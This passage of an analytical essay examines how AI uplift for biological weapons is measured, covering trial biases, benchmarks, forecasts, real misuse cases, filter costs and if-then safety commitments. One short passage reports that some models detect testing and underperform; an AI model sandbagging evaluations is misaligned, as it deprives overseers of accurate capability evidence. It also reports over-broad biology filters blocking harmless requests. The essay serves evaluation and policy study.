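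AI evaluations would do badly by these standards. Biologists understand the laboratory steps, but nobody knows what stops most would-be attackers. Anthropic's planning trials and Active Site's laboratory trial could serve as the equivalent of two species, but their results differed. An exam score is also far removed from the outcome that matters, though success in a laboratory is closer.

The Animal Rule's strict conditions take time to meet. Aebersold (2011), in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, counts only two approvals in the rule's first nine years, despite massive federal investment. In one respect, delay was less of a problem for drug developers than it is for AI evaluators, because anthrax didn't change between 2002 and 2011, while a trial of an AI model can be out of date within months.

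### Errors that hide danger

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out that a model has a given harmful capability, and that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case.

One reason is weak elicitation. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. Use among all participants with access ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. People who were better at using the models might have done much better.

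The trial's data neither support nor rule out that conclusion. Hong and colleagues found that heavier use was associated with somewhat higher odds of success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and that uploading more images was associated with slightly lower odds (0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), but both intervals are wide. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

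With more practice, people may learn what these participants did not. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in a person who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about them. Another complained that people don't distinguish between how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release. Trials measure current performance, but safety decisions usually depend on the later performance. Zhang and colleagues drew a similar lesson from finding that models working alone often beat the novices who used them.

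Evaluations with small computing budgets can also miss an ability. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats test scores as typically a lower bound on what a model can do, because a motivated user could give it better tools, extra training or more background information than the evaluators did. The user could also make more attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). But someone still has to recognise the correct answer, so extra attempts help an expert more than a novice.

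Some models also detect that they are being tested and may underperform. SecureBio considers this an increasingly relevant problem that nobody has conclusively solved.

Other errors come from a study's design. Researchers can usually test only one route to a weapon, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Companies can also change a model during a long trial. One cybersecurity researcher noticed many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model.

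A trial underestimates uplift if people in the comparison group secretly use a model. If a share *c* of them do, and benefit as much as everyone else, the measured gain is (1 − *c*) times the true one. With 20% cheating, a true gain of 30 percentage points would be measured as 24. This is a bigger problem than in most drug trials, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people admit to cheating. In the Active Site trial, where laptops and the network blocked chatbots, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

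### Errors that exaggerate it

Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. If only one in five attackers could do so without getting caught, a model that raised success in a supplied laboratory by 10 percentage points would raise success among all attackers by only 2 points. The ratio between success with and without the model would stay the same, so a headline such as "twice as likely to succeed" would not show this smaller increase.

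The study also made it unusually easy for participants to persevere. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. They didn't have to hide their work from the police or their families. The models had no filters to block dangerous questions. That is appropriate for measuring capability, but the results overstate the help most people could get from the public versions.

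Rodriguez and colleagues found that Active Site had marked the choice of materials in the DNA task too generously, which made the models' advice look more helpful than it was. The error did not affect the trial's main result, which was based on instrument readings and DNA sequencing, both much harder to mark generously than a written plan.

Benchmark scores can be too high because the answers have leaked into a model's training data, or for reasons unrelated to biology. Chan and colleagues warn that models can solve some tests on DNA sequences by using simple features such as sequence length.

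According to METR (2026), nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. This may well depend on the attacker. Someone without money, patience or a laboratory would probably do worse than the volunteers, while an able person who practised for a year might do better. The second attacker adds more to the risk of a catastrophe, so I would give more weight to errors that make trials underestimate the effect.

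More realistic studies would reduce both kinds of error. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they are often slow and expensive, and that in areas of national security they can themselves be a risk.

### Comparing cheap tests with expensive trials

SecureBio ranks evidence on biological risk in four tiers, from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, computer-based tests such as benchmarks, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. Less convincing evidence can still be useful, since benchmarks are much cheaper than trials to run again for each new model. SecureBio develops benchmarks and so has an interest in defending them, but it still ranks them below trials. It considers Active Site's uplift study the only one so far that was large enough.

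SecureBio's main proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured signs of immunity, such as antibody levels, to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. After a laboratory trial, researchers would read the participants' conversations with models to find where the advice helped or misled them. They would then check whether a benchmark detects the same strengths and mistakes, and write new questions where it doesn't. Evaluators could give those questions to each new model before its release. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis is an early step in this direction because it identified specific mistakes that newer models no longer make.

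Zhang and colleagues and Active Site both studied novices using many of the same models from 2025, so their results allow a rough comparison between written tests and laboratory work. On Zhang and colleagues' written and computing tasks, novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of being correct compared with those without. In Active Site's laboratory study, people with models did no better on the core tasks than those with only the internet, and a later statistical estimate found only a 1.32-fold gain in their success rate. Written tests therefore seem to have greatly overstated how much those models could help a novice in a laboratory. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies used different people and tasks.

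One comparison can't show whether higher benchmark scores go with more uplift. With four trials, each of a different model, the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten trials, 0.63 would be enough. METR proposes two trials a year, so ten would take five years, although testing several models separately in each trial would speed this up.

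Even a strong correlation could mislead evaluators, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. METR notes that benchmark scores in different subjects often rise and fall together. A programming test might therefore predict laboratory uplift as well as a virology exam does. This would become a problem if a developer changed one ability without the other, for example by removing virology from a model's training data. The programming score would stay high, and evaluators who relied on it would miss the change. They can guard against this by checking that a biology test predicts laboratory results better than unrelated tests do.

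### Repeating trials as models change

A trial that finds no uplift may no longer apply once a better model comes out, whereas a finding of substantial uplift remains informative for years because later models are unlikely to be much less capable. Repeating a trial is harder than rerunning a benchmark because researchers need new participants each time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that participants six months later will also be more used to working with AI, so a higher success rate could reflect either better models or users with more practice.

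METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone the same task at the same stage of AI history. They had eight hours to make a program that trains AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they were roughly 1.8 times as fast.

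The pilot concerned AI research, but biologists could use the same method. They could measure how many weeks novices with a new model need to get as far as novices with an old one did in eight weeks. This measure would use everyone's progress, including that of the many people who never finish. It would also avoid the need for a comparison group without AI, whose members might be tempted to cheat.

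The drawback of comparing each new model with the previous one is that the trial measures only the latest gain. If four successive models each gave a 1.8-fold speed-up over the one before, the total would be about 10.5-fold, yet no single trial would show a dramatic gain. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers could keep an old model as a fixed baseline if its developer agrees not to change or withdraw it. METR also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out, for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence.

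### Recording forecasts before the results

Evaluators rely on expert judgement for questions that no trial can cover, so its accuracy matters. The Forecasting Research Institute tested it by asking 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the Active Site results before they came out. The figures below are each group's median forecast of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

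| | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast was about 5 percentage points too high for the internet group and 22 points too high for the group with models. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off, with forecasts 23 and 35 points too high. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

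The virologists were about as wrong as the superforecasters about uplift. Their median forecasts imply a gain of 10 points from using models, compared with 8 points for the superforecasters, but the true difference was slightly below zero. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices whether or not they used models, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Specialists may make the same mistake when they judge whether an amateur could follow a plan.

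The institute also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results most accurately gave a median of 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed noticeably. The change was modest, considering how wrong most of them had been about the trial. They apparently thought novices' laboratory skill was only a small part of the risk.

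Forecasters also said how the results of a future trial with newer models would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without (a fivefold uplift), their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Because the forecasters gave these estimates in advance, anyone who later dismisses a fivefold uplift as irrelevant, or treats it as proof of imminent disaster, will have to explain why the forecasters expected something in between.

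They did not expect such a result soon. After learning what had happened in 2025, they predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to produce more uplift. A repeat would test both views.

Nobody can test the outbreak forecasts in the same way, because a 2028 without such an outbreak would be almost as likely if the risk were 0.7% as if it were 0.3%. People who predict trials well may also predict epidemics well, but that is an assumption. The exercise is therefore a much better check of experts' judgement about laboratories than about catastrophes.

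### Studying real misuse

AI companies can see what people actually ask their models to do, which no trial shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented them as civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In another case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weaker models, and the company judged that those models had given limited help,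 mostly with data analysis and planning.

A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application about viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher was looking for painkillers but was also collecting molecules that can paralyse. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

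Anthropic could not tell whether any of this was hostile. The knowledge that someone needs to make a virus more dangerous can also help someone else develop a vaccine against it. Bayes' rule shows why reading the messages more closely may not help:

**odds of hostile intent after reading = odds before × (chance that a hostile researcher would write this ÷ chance that a legitimate one would)**

If both would write the same grant application, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An openly malicious request would change them a great deal, but a sophisticated attacker has no reason to make one. The researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme in which most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

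Evidence from outside the conversation can help more. The first case was more worrying because it involved a military institute, and the last because of its vague progress reports. Hidden identities are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic doesn't offer its models where these researchers were, so even a harmless scientist there would have to hide their identity to use them. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It could ban the accounts for breaking its rules on location without settling what their owners intended.

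Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who read Anthropic's report before publication and saw in it "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic is more cautious. It calls the people involved working scientists, does not assert that they meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

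The cases do help check whether the trials recruit the right people. All five involved trained scientists, several with state support, whereas the largest trials recruited novices or students. Still, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists who considered lower barriers for less-skilled groups and states to be AI's main threat. Five cases can't show that the specialists are wrong, because Anthropic chose unusual examples and may never notice a novice who asks innocent-looking questions. But the cases are a good reason to run trials with experts, since nobody has published any yet.

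The cases provide much less evidence about uplift. Anthropic saw what Claude contributed, but not how far the researchers would have got without it or whether their experiments worked. Uplift might also be unclear after an actual attack. SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI in this way to be almost capable of an attack already and to need only a little extra help. Investigators would then have to work out, with no comparison group, whether the attacker would have failed without the model.

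## What should be done when the tests cannot settle the question?

AI companies can't wait until someone has checked their tests against real attacks, because people are already using the models. Anthropic says it is in a "zone of ambiguity" on biology, where its quick tests don't convincingly show that the risk is either low or high.

### Who has to prove what?

OpenAI thinks companies should act before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but thought the stakes justified acting anyway.

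Anthropic's policy was similar when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold, and also for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below one. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, recommends that other developers follow the example of OpenAI, which classed ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence.

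Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who say a model is dangerous. In their 2024 review, they urged researchers to study the whole chain from an idea to the release of a biological weapon, including access to materials and laboratories, and to pay more attention to models built for biology. They also wanted policymakers to support better tests before making any tests compulsory. They object to rules based on weak tests, not to safety measures in general.

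Nobody is allowed to test every step from a model's advice to a biological attack, so a government that demands proof covering all of them can get it only from a real attack. It could instead accept proof that a model helps people in a harmless laboratory trial, but such trials take months and can easily miss a modest effect.

A third group would act early, starting with a small response to weak evidence and expanding it as the evidence gets stronger. All three groups have to weigh the wasted money and hindered research that come from strong safeguards on a harmless model against the many deaths that could result from weak safeguards on a dangerous one.

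### What precaution costs

Suppose that safeguards cost *C* and have a probability *p* of averting a loss *L*. Their expected benefit is *pL*, so they are worth their cost when

**p > C ÷ L**

A risk can be too small for any trial to detect and still be large enough to justify safeguards. For example, safeguards that cost $1 billion a year would be worth having if they had more than a 0.1% chance each year of preventing $1 trillion in damage, because the damage would be a thousand times the cost.

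People who accept the formula can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree enormously about *p*, the chance that a catastrophe would happen without the safeguards but not with them. This is much harder to estimate than whether a model can help an attacker. The forecasters who predicted the Active Site results gave a median chance of 0.3% for a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If these figures represent the risk without safeguards, then at 0.005%, even safeguards that prevented every such outbreak would fall short of the 0.1% break-even by a factor of 20. At 1%, they would need to prevent only one outbreak in ten to break even.

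The formula is also easy to abuse. If someone claims that the loss would be a million times the cost, the break-even probability drops to one in a million. By the rule of three, it would take about three million years without an attack to show that the yearly risk was below that.

Another weakness is that the formula compares safeguards only with doing nothing. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most of what people should do to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Suppose $1 billion spent on AI filters cut the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points, and the same amount spent checking orders for synthetic DNA cut it by 0.5 points. Both would pass the test, but the DNA checks would be the better use of the money. This is a good argument for governments to consider, but a weaker reason for an AI company to skip its filters, because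 the company can't make DNA sellers check their customers.

The formula also treats *C* as a single number, although the people who bear it are often not the ones who decide. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and used a filter to pass them to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from users that harmless requests set off the filter and that some sessions stopped midway.

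In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic therefore now lets Fable 5 answer at least 85% of the requests that the old filter blocked in those tests.

Large numbers of false alarms are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose that ten out of a million biology questions come from would-be attackers, and that a filter catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 2% of the others. It would block nearly 20,000 harmless questions to stop nine dangerous ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would leave about 3,000. If the filter still caught the same nine questions and the cost fell in proportion, the break-even probability would drop from 0.1% to 0.015%. Some sceptics could therefore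 come to support a better filter without changing their estimate of the risk. Anthropic reports that the new filter still generally blocks harmful requests, but gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it blocks fewer of them than the old one did.

The 85% figure probably overstates the benefit, because most of it goes to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A blocked question is likely to set these researchers back more than it would a student, and if it delays a vaccine, people could die. Filters can't easily separate this research from weapons work by topic, because scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

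Anthropic has started to give vetted life scientists access to some models with looser safeguards. This reduces the burden on people at established institutions, but probably helps independent researchers less, because they may find it harder to show that their work is legitimate. At launch, Anthropic's alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Blocking nearly all of biology was crude, but it let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

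### When one missing piece is enough

The wording of a threshold can bias a decision before anyone weighs the consequences. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 covers the whole process of designing and using a weapon, including checking that the agent works, preparing it for use and spreading it. Evaluators need evidence about all of these stages to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but they can argue that it hasn't by pointing to one stage where the evidence is missing or doubtful. Because nobody is allowed to test the later stages, some evidence will always be missing.

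Suppose a model can provide the necessary help at four stages, and the test for each stage has an 80% chance of revealing this. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four reveal it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Evaluators who required all four results would wrongly conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold about 59% of the time, even if they were competent and honest.

Gaps in a model's abilities still matter. If a model can't help with an essential stage and the attackers can't manage that stage themselves, they won't get a weapon. But it is a mistake to treat a lack of evidence that a model can help with a stage as proof that it can't. The tilt also reverses if a company has to show that its model lacks the ability, because one doubtful stage is then enough to keep the safeguards in place. Anthropic treated Opus 4 in roughly this way.

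Anthropic has so far judged that no model has crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but it has strengthened its filters anyway. That was sensible, but no prior commitment required it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result would lead the company to add more protections or remove the ones it has.

### Warning levels before the threshold

One remedy is to keep the present thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level would concern a single bottleneck and depend on something that evaluators can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with a model or how many of its mistakes an expert has to correct. The company would choose the level and the response before seeing any results. An invented example might look like this:

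| Result | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| Novices with the model finish a harmless laboratory task in two-thirds of the usual time | Run a larger trial and start building stronger filters |
| Protocols written with the model have fewer than two critical mistakes on average | Limit detailed help on related topics to vetted users |
| Generalists with the model match specialists in two blind exercises in a row | Apply the full protections for novel weapons |

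Companies could no longer use missing evidence about other stages as a reason to do nothing, because none of these levels is meant to cover the whole chain. A company whose model reached one of the levels would have to respond or explain why it had not.

Anthropic's own policy contains a precedent. In 2024 the company replaced a threshold for AI systems that act autonomously with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. In its current policy, Anthropic also suggests that earlier and easier thresholds might make sense for automated AI research, but it has set none below its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

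Anthropic's past results show how such triggers can go wrong. Graders put the work that teams did with Claude Mythos 5 at 72.5 days, and the work done with the more capable Mythos 5.2, on different tasks, at 15 days. A trigger set at 30 days would therefore have gone off only for the weaker model. A limit of six critical failures per protocol would have flagged Claude Opus 4.5 but not its successor, whose users had one day less to do the work. For a trigger to be useful, the task, time limit and marking scheme must stay the same from one test to the next.

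Under fixed conditions, the trigger might instead go off for nearly every new model, because models tend to improve in most subjects at once. Suppose one new model in five removes a bottleneck, and the trigger goes off for 90% of those models and 60% of the others. When it goes off, the probability that the model has removed a bottleneck rises from 20% to only 27%. If the trigger went off for 10% of the others, the probability would rise to 69%.

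A model that gets better at planning and finding mistakes in every field also becomes more useful to an attacker, so general progress is part of the danger. Evaluators would leave out that part if they tried to make a trigger more specific by giving people a comparable task outside biology and counting only the extra improvement in biology.

A trigger that mostly follows general progress is therefore still good enough for a response that imposes little burden, such as another trial, but it is a poor basis for blocking thousands of researchers. The break-even formula supports this distinction, because a less burdensome response is worth making at a much lower probability.

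### If-then commitments

Warning levels are one kind of if-then commitment, in which people agree beforehand to take a particular action if they observe a particular event. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) gives an example from 2023, when bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The US national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars within days.

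Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained person-to-person spread as the sign of an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases and recommended that the adviser wait. Agreeing on the sign in advance kept them from overreacting, and it would also have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology:

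| If there is evidence that | Then |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that once required expert judgement | Independent evaluators should probe models before release |
| Someone ordered a worrying AI-designed DNA sequence or ran it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools should have watermarks and tracing |
| AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers and automated laboratories should face wider screening |

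These triggers are more useful than one such as "a model answered a dangerous question", because they concern the step from knowledge to laboratory work. But some of the responses would have to be in place before the trigger occurs. Without a watermark, for example, a DNA supplier might not know that an AI tool had designed a sequence.

The triggers also have no numerical thresholds. Britain's AI Security Institute has already found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and people could argue indefinitely about whether that satisfies the first trigger or the third. Epidemiologists have a much clearer idea of what counts as sustained spread between people than anyone has of what would satisfy these triggers.

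Governments and AI companies have not agreed on such triggers. In October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary agreement that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that the agreement largely lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Specialists seem to favor the if-then approach. RAND and NTI brought about 25 of them together in Paris in 2025, and RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support for linking measurable hazards to responses chosen in advance. This is a useful guide to professional opinion, but it doesn't show that such schemes work.

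RAND has since developed a scheme for specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026) identifies hazardous abilities, considers the level at which each becomes a serious risk and matches it to a policy response. It also includes steps that policymakers can take beforehand. RAND developed the scheme because no existing mechanism links safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and current rules can't keep up with new abilities.

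The "if" part may be easier for these tools than for a chatbot. A tool that predicts one property of a protein does a narrow job, so evaluators can check its predictions against experiments without judging whether a whole team could build a weapon. Because a tool needs suitable data to learn from, governments could also start watching for a new ability before the tool exists, when someone assembles the necessary data set.

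The "then" part is harder because many groups release biological tools, so a promise by one company would cover few of them. Once a tool is public, the most promising responses probably come at a later step, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. Transformer found in early 2026 that the United States did not require such checks. By October, a bipartisan bill on the subject had not advanced since January, according to Panjabi.

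### Building safeguards before the results arrive

A company that has promised to strengthen its safeguards needs to have them ready. METR advises companies to decide separately when to start building safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. The recent filters for biological and other weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a worrying trial result before starting would have to delay its next release or release a model with hastily built safeguards.

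Active Site's trial took about eight months from the first laboratory sessions to the published results. If a company waited for those results and then took six months to build a filter, people could have used the model without one for about 14 months. A company that built the filter during the trial could switch it on as soon as the results arrived, shortening that period to about eight months.

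METR also expects early use to improve safeguards, because stress tests and customers' complaints reveal false alarms. For example, Anthropic greatly reduced the false alarms from Fable 5's filter within about two months of the launch. The drawback is that a company may build safeguards it never needs, but this usually does less harm than blocking legitimate research, because a filter that isn't switched on doesn't inconvenience anyone.

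If trials began twice a year, as METR proposes, a model released just after one started could not be tested until the next, six months later. At Active Site's pace, the results would take another eight months, arriving 14 months after the model's release. The average delay would be about 11 months (3 + 8), much longer than the few months of higher risk that METR thinks may be tolerable, so researchers would have to report results faster.

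More frequent testing might not help. Anthropic used to require comprehensive tests every three months, but found that this led its teams to prioritize frequency over quality, so it changed the interval to six months.

METR acknowledges that the proposal fails if the stakes between trials are too high, if the gap between trials is too long, or if a developer can't reverse a release. Open-weight models are the clearest example of an irreversible release. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If its developer fixes the problem after 11 months, the total added risk is about 0.09 points. If people can download the model and keep using it for ten years, it is about 1 point, or 11 times as much. The difference would be smaller if better open models soon replaced it, because attackers would then gain less from the old one.

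Keeping the weights private doesn't make a release completely reversible either. Someone might steal the weights, and users can keep any answers they received before the company tightened its filters.

Biological tools pose the same problem on a larger scale. Most are open source, as Transformer notes, and nobody can withdraw what people have already downloaded. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, found no correlation between how openly a tool is available and how much harm someone could do with it, which suggests that developers haven't been holding back the more dangerous tools.

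An irreversible release has to wait for the trial. The case for waiting is strongest when the model is clearly more capable than the models people can already download, because a delay of some months would then do little harm compared with a permanent mistake. Holding back a model that is no better than those already available would prevent little. Developers could also try to remove the dangerous ability before release. Manheim suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data entirely, and thinks the added safety would probably justify the loss to research.

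### Can precaution be corrected?

Sceptics object that precaution can become impossible to correct. If a company strengthens its safeguards when a trial finds uplift but calls for a bigger trial when it finds none, trial results can only make its policy stricter. This is inconsistent with probability theory, in which a null result must lower the estimated danger if a positive result would raise it.

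How much a null result should lower the estimated probability that a model is dangerous depends on how likely the trial was to detect a real effect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model gives novices substantial help, and that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting that help if it is real and a 5% chance of a false positive if it isn't. A null result then lowers the probability from 30% to about 8%. But Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At that detection rate, a null result lowers the probability only to about 22%. The sceptics are right that null results should count, but one from a trial so likely to miss a real effect shouldn't change a decision much.

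When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said that it might remove or adjust the stronger protections if further testing showed that the model had not passed the threshold. But it didn't specify what result would show this, and it has since committed to maintaining or improving those protections for models that reach CB-1.

Companies can answer the sceptics by committing in advance to loosen their safeguards after some trial results and tighten them after others. For example, a company could promise to relax its filters on certain topics if a trial ruled out a gain of 10 percentage points in the success rate, and to extend them if it showed a larger gain. Active Site's results, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points, would have met the condition for relaxing the filters. Ten points may be too generous a limit, since even a gain of 5 points means 50 more successes for every 1,000 attempts.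 But people could argue about the limit before the trial instead of about what the result meant afterwards.

The company would also have to say which later models the result covered, because newer ones would be available by the time the result arrived. It could apply the result only to models that score no higher than the tested ones on benchmarks that predict laboratory success. Nobody has established which benchmarks those are, so for now such a commitment would have to expire quickly.

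Experience with advance commitments is mixed. Anthropic says its commitments pushed it to develop better filters, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic found its preset levels much more ambiguous than it had expected. It had also hoped that crossing one would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action. In 2024, it had already stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss new risks or trigger too early.

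Expensive commitments can also discourage honesty. GovAI explains that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive protections or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare it. Smaller steps would weaken that incentive because each would be less expensive.

A more reliable solution is to let someone outside the company decide whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties judged whether each developer's safety argument was adequate. Without outside judges, a company can reword a trigger when a model gets close to meeting it. Outsiders can at least see when this happens if the company publishes every version of its policy, as Anthropic does.
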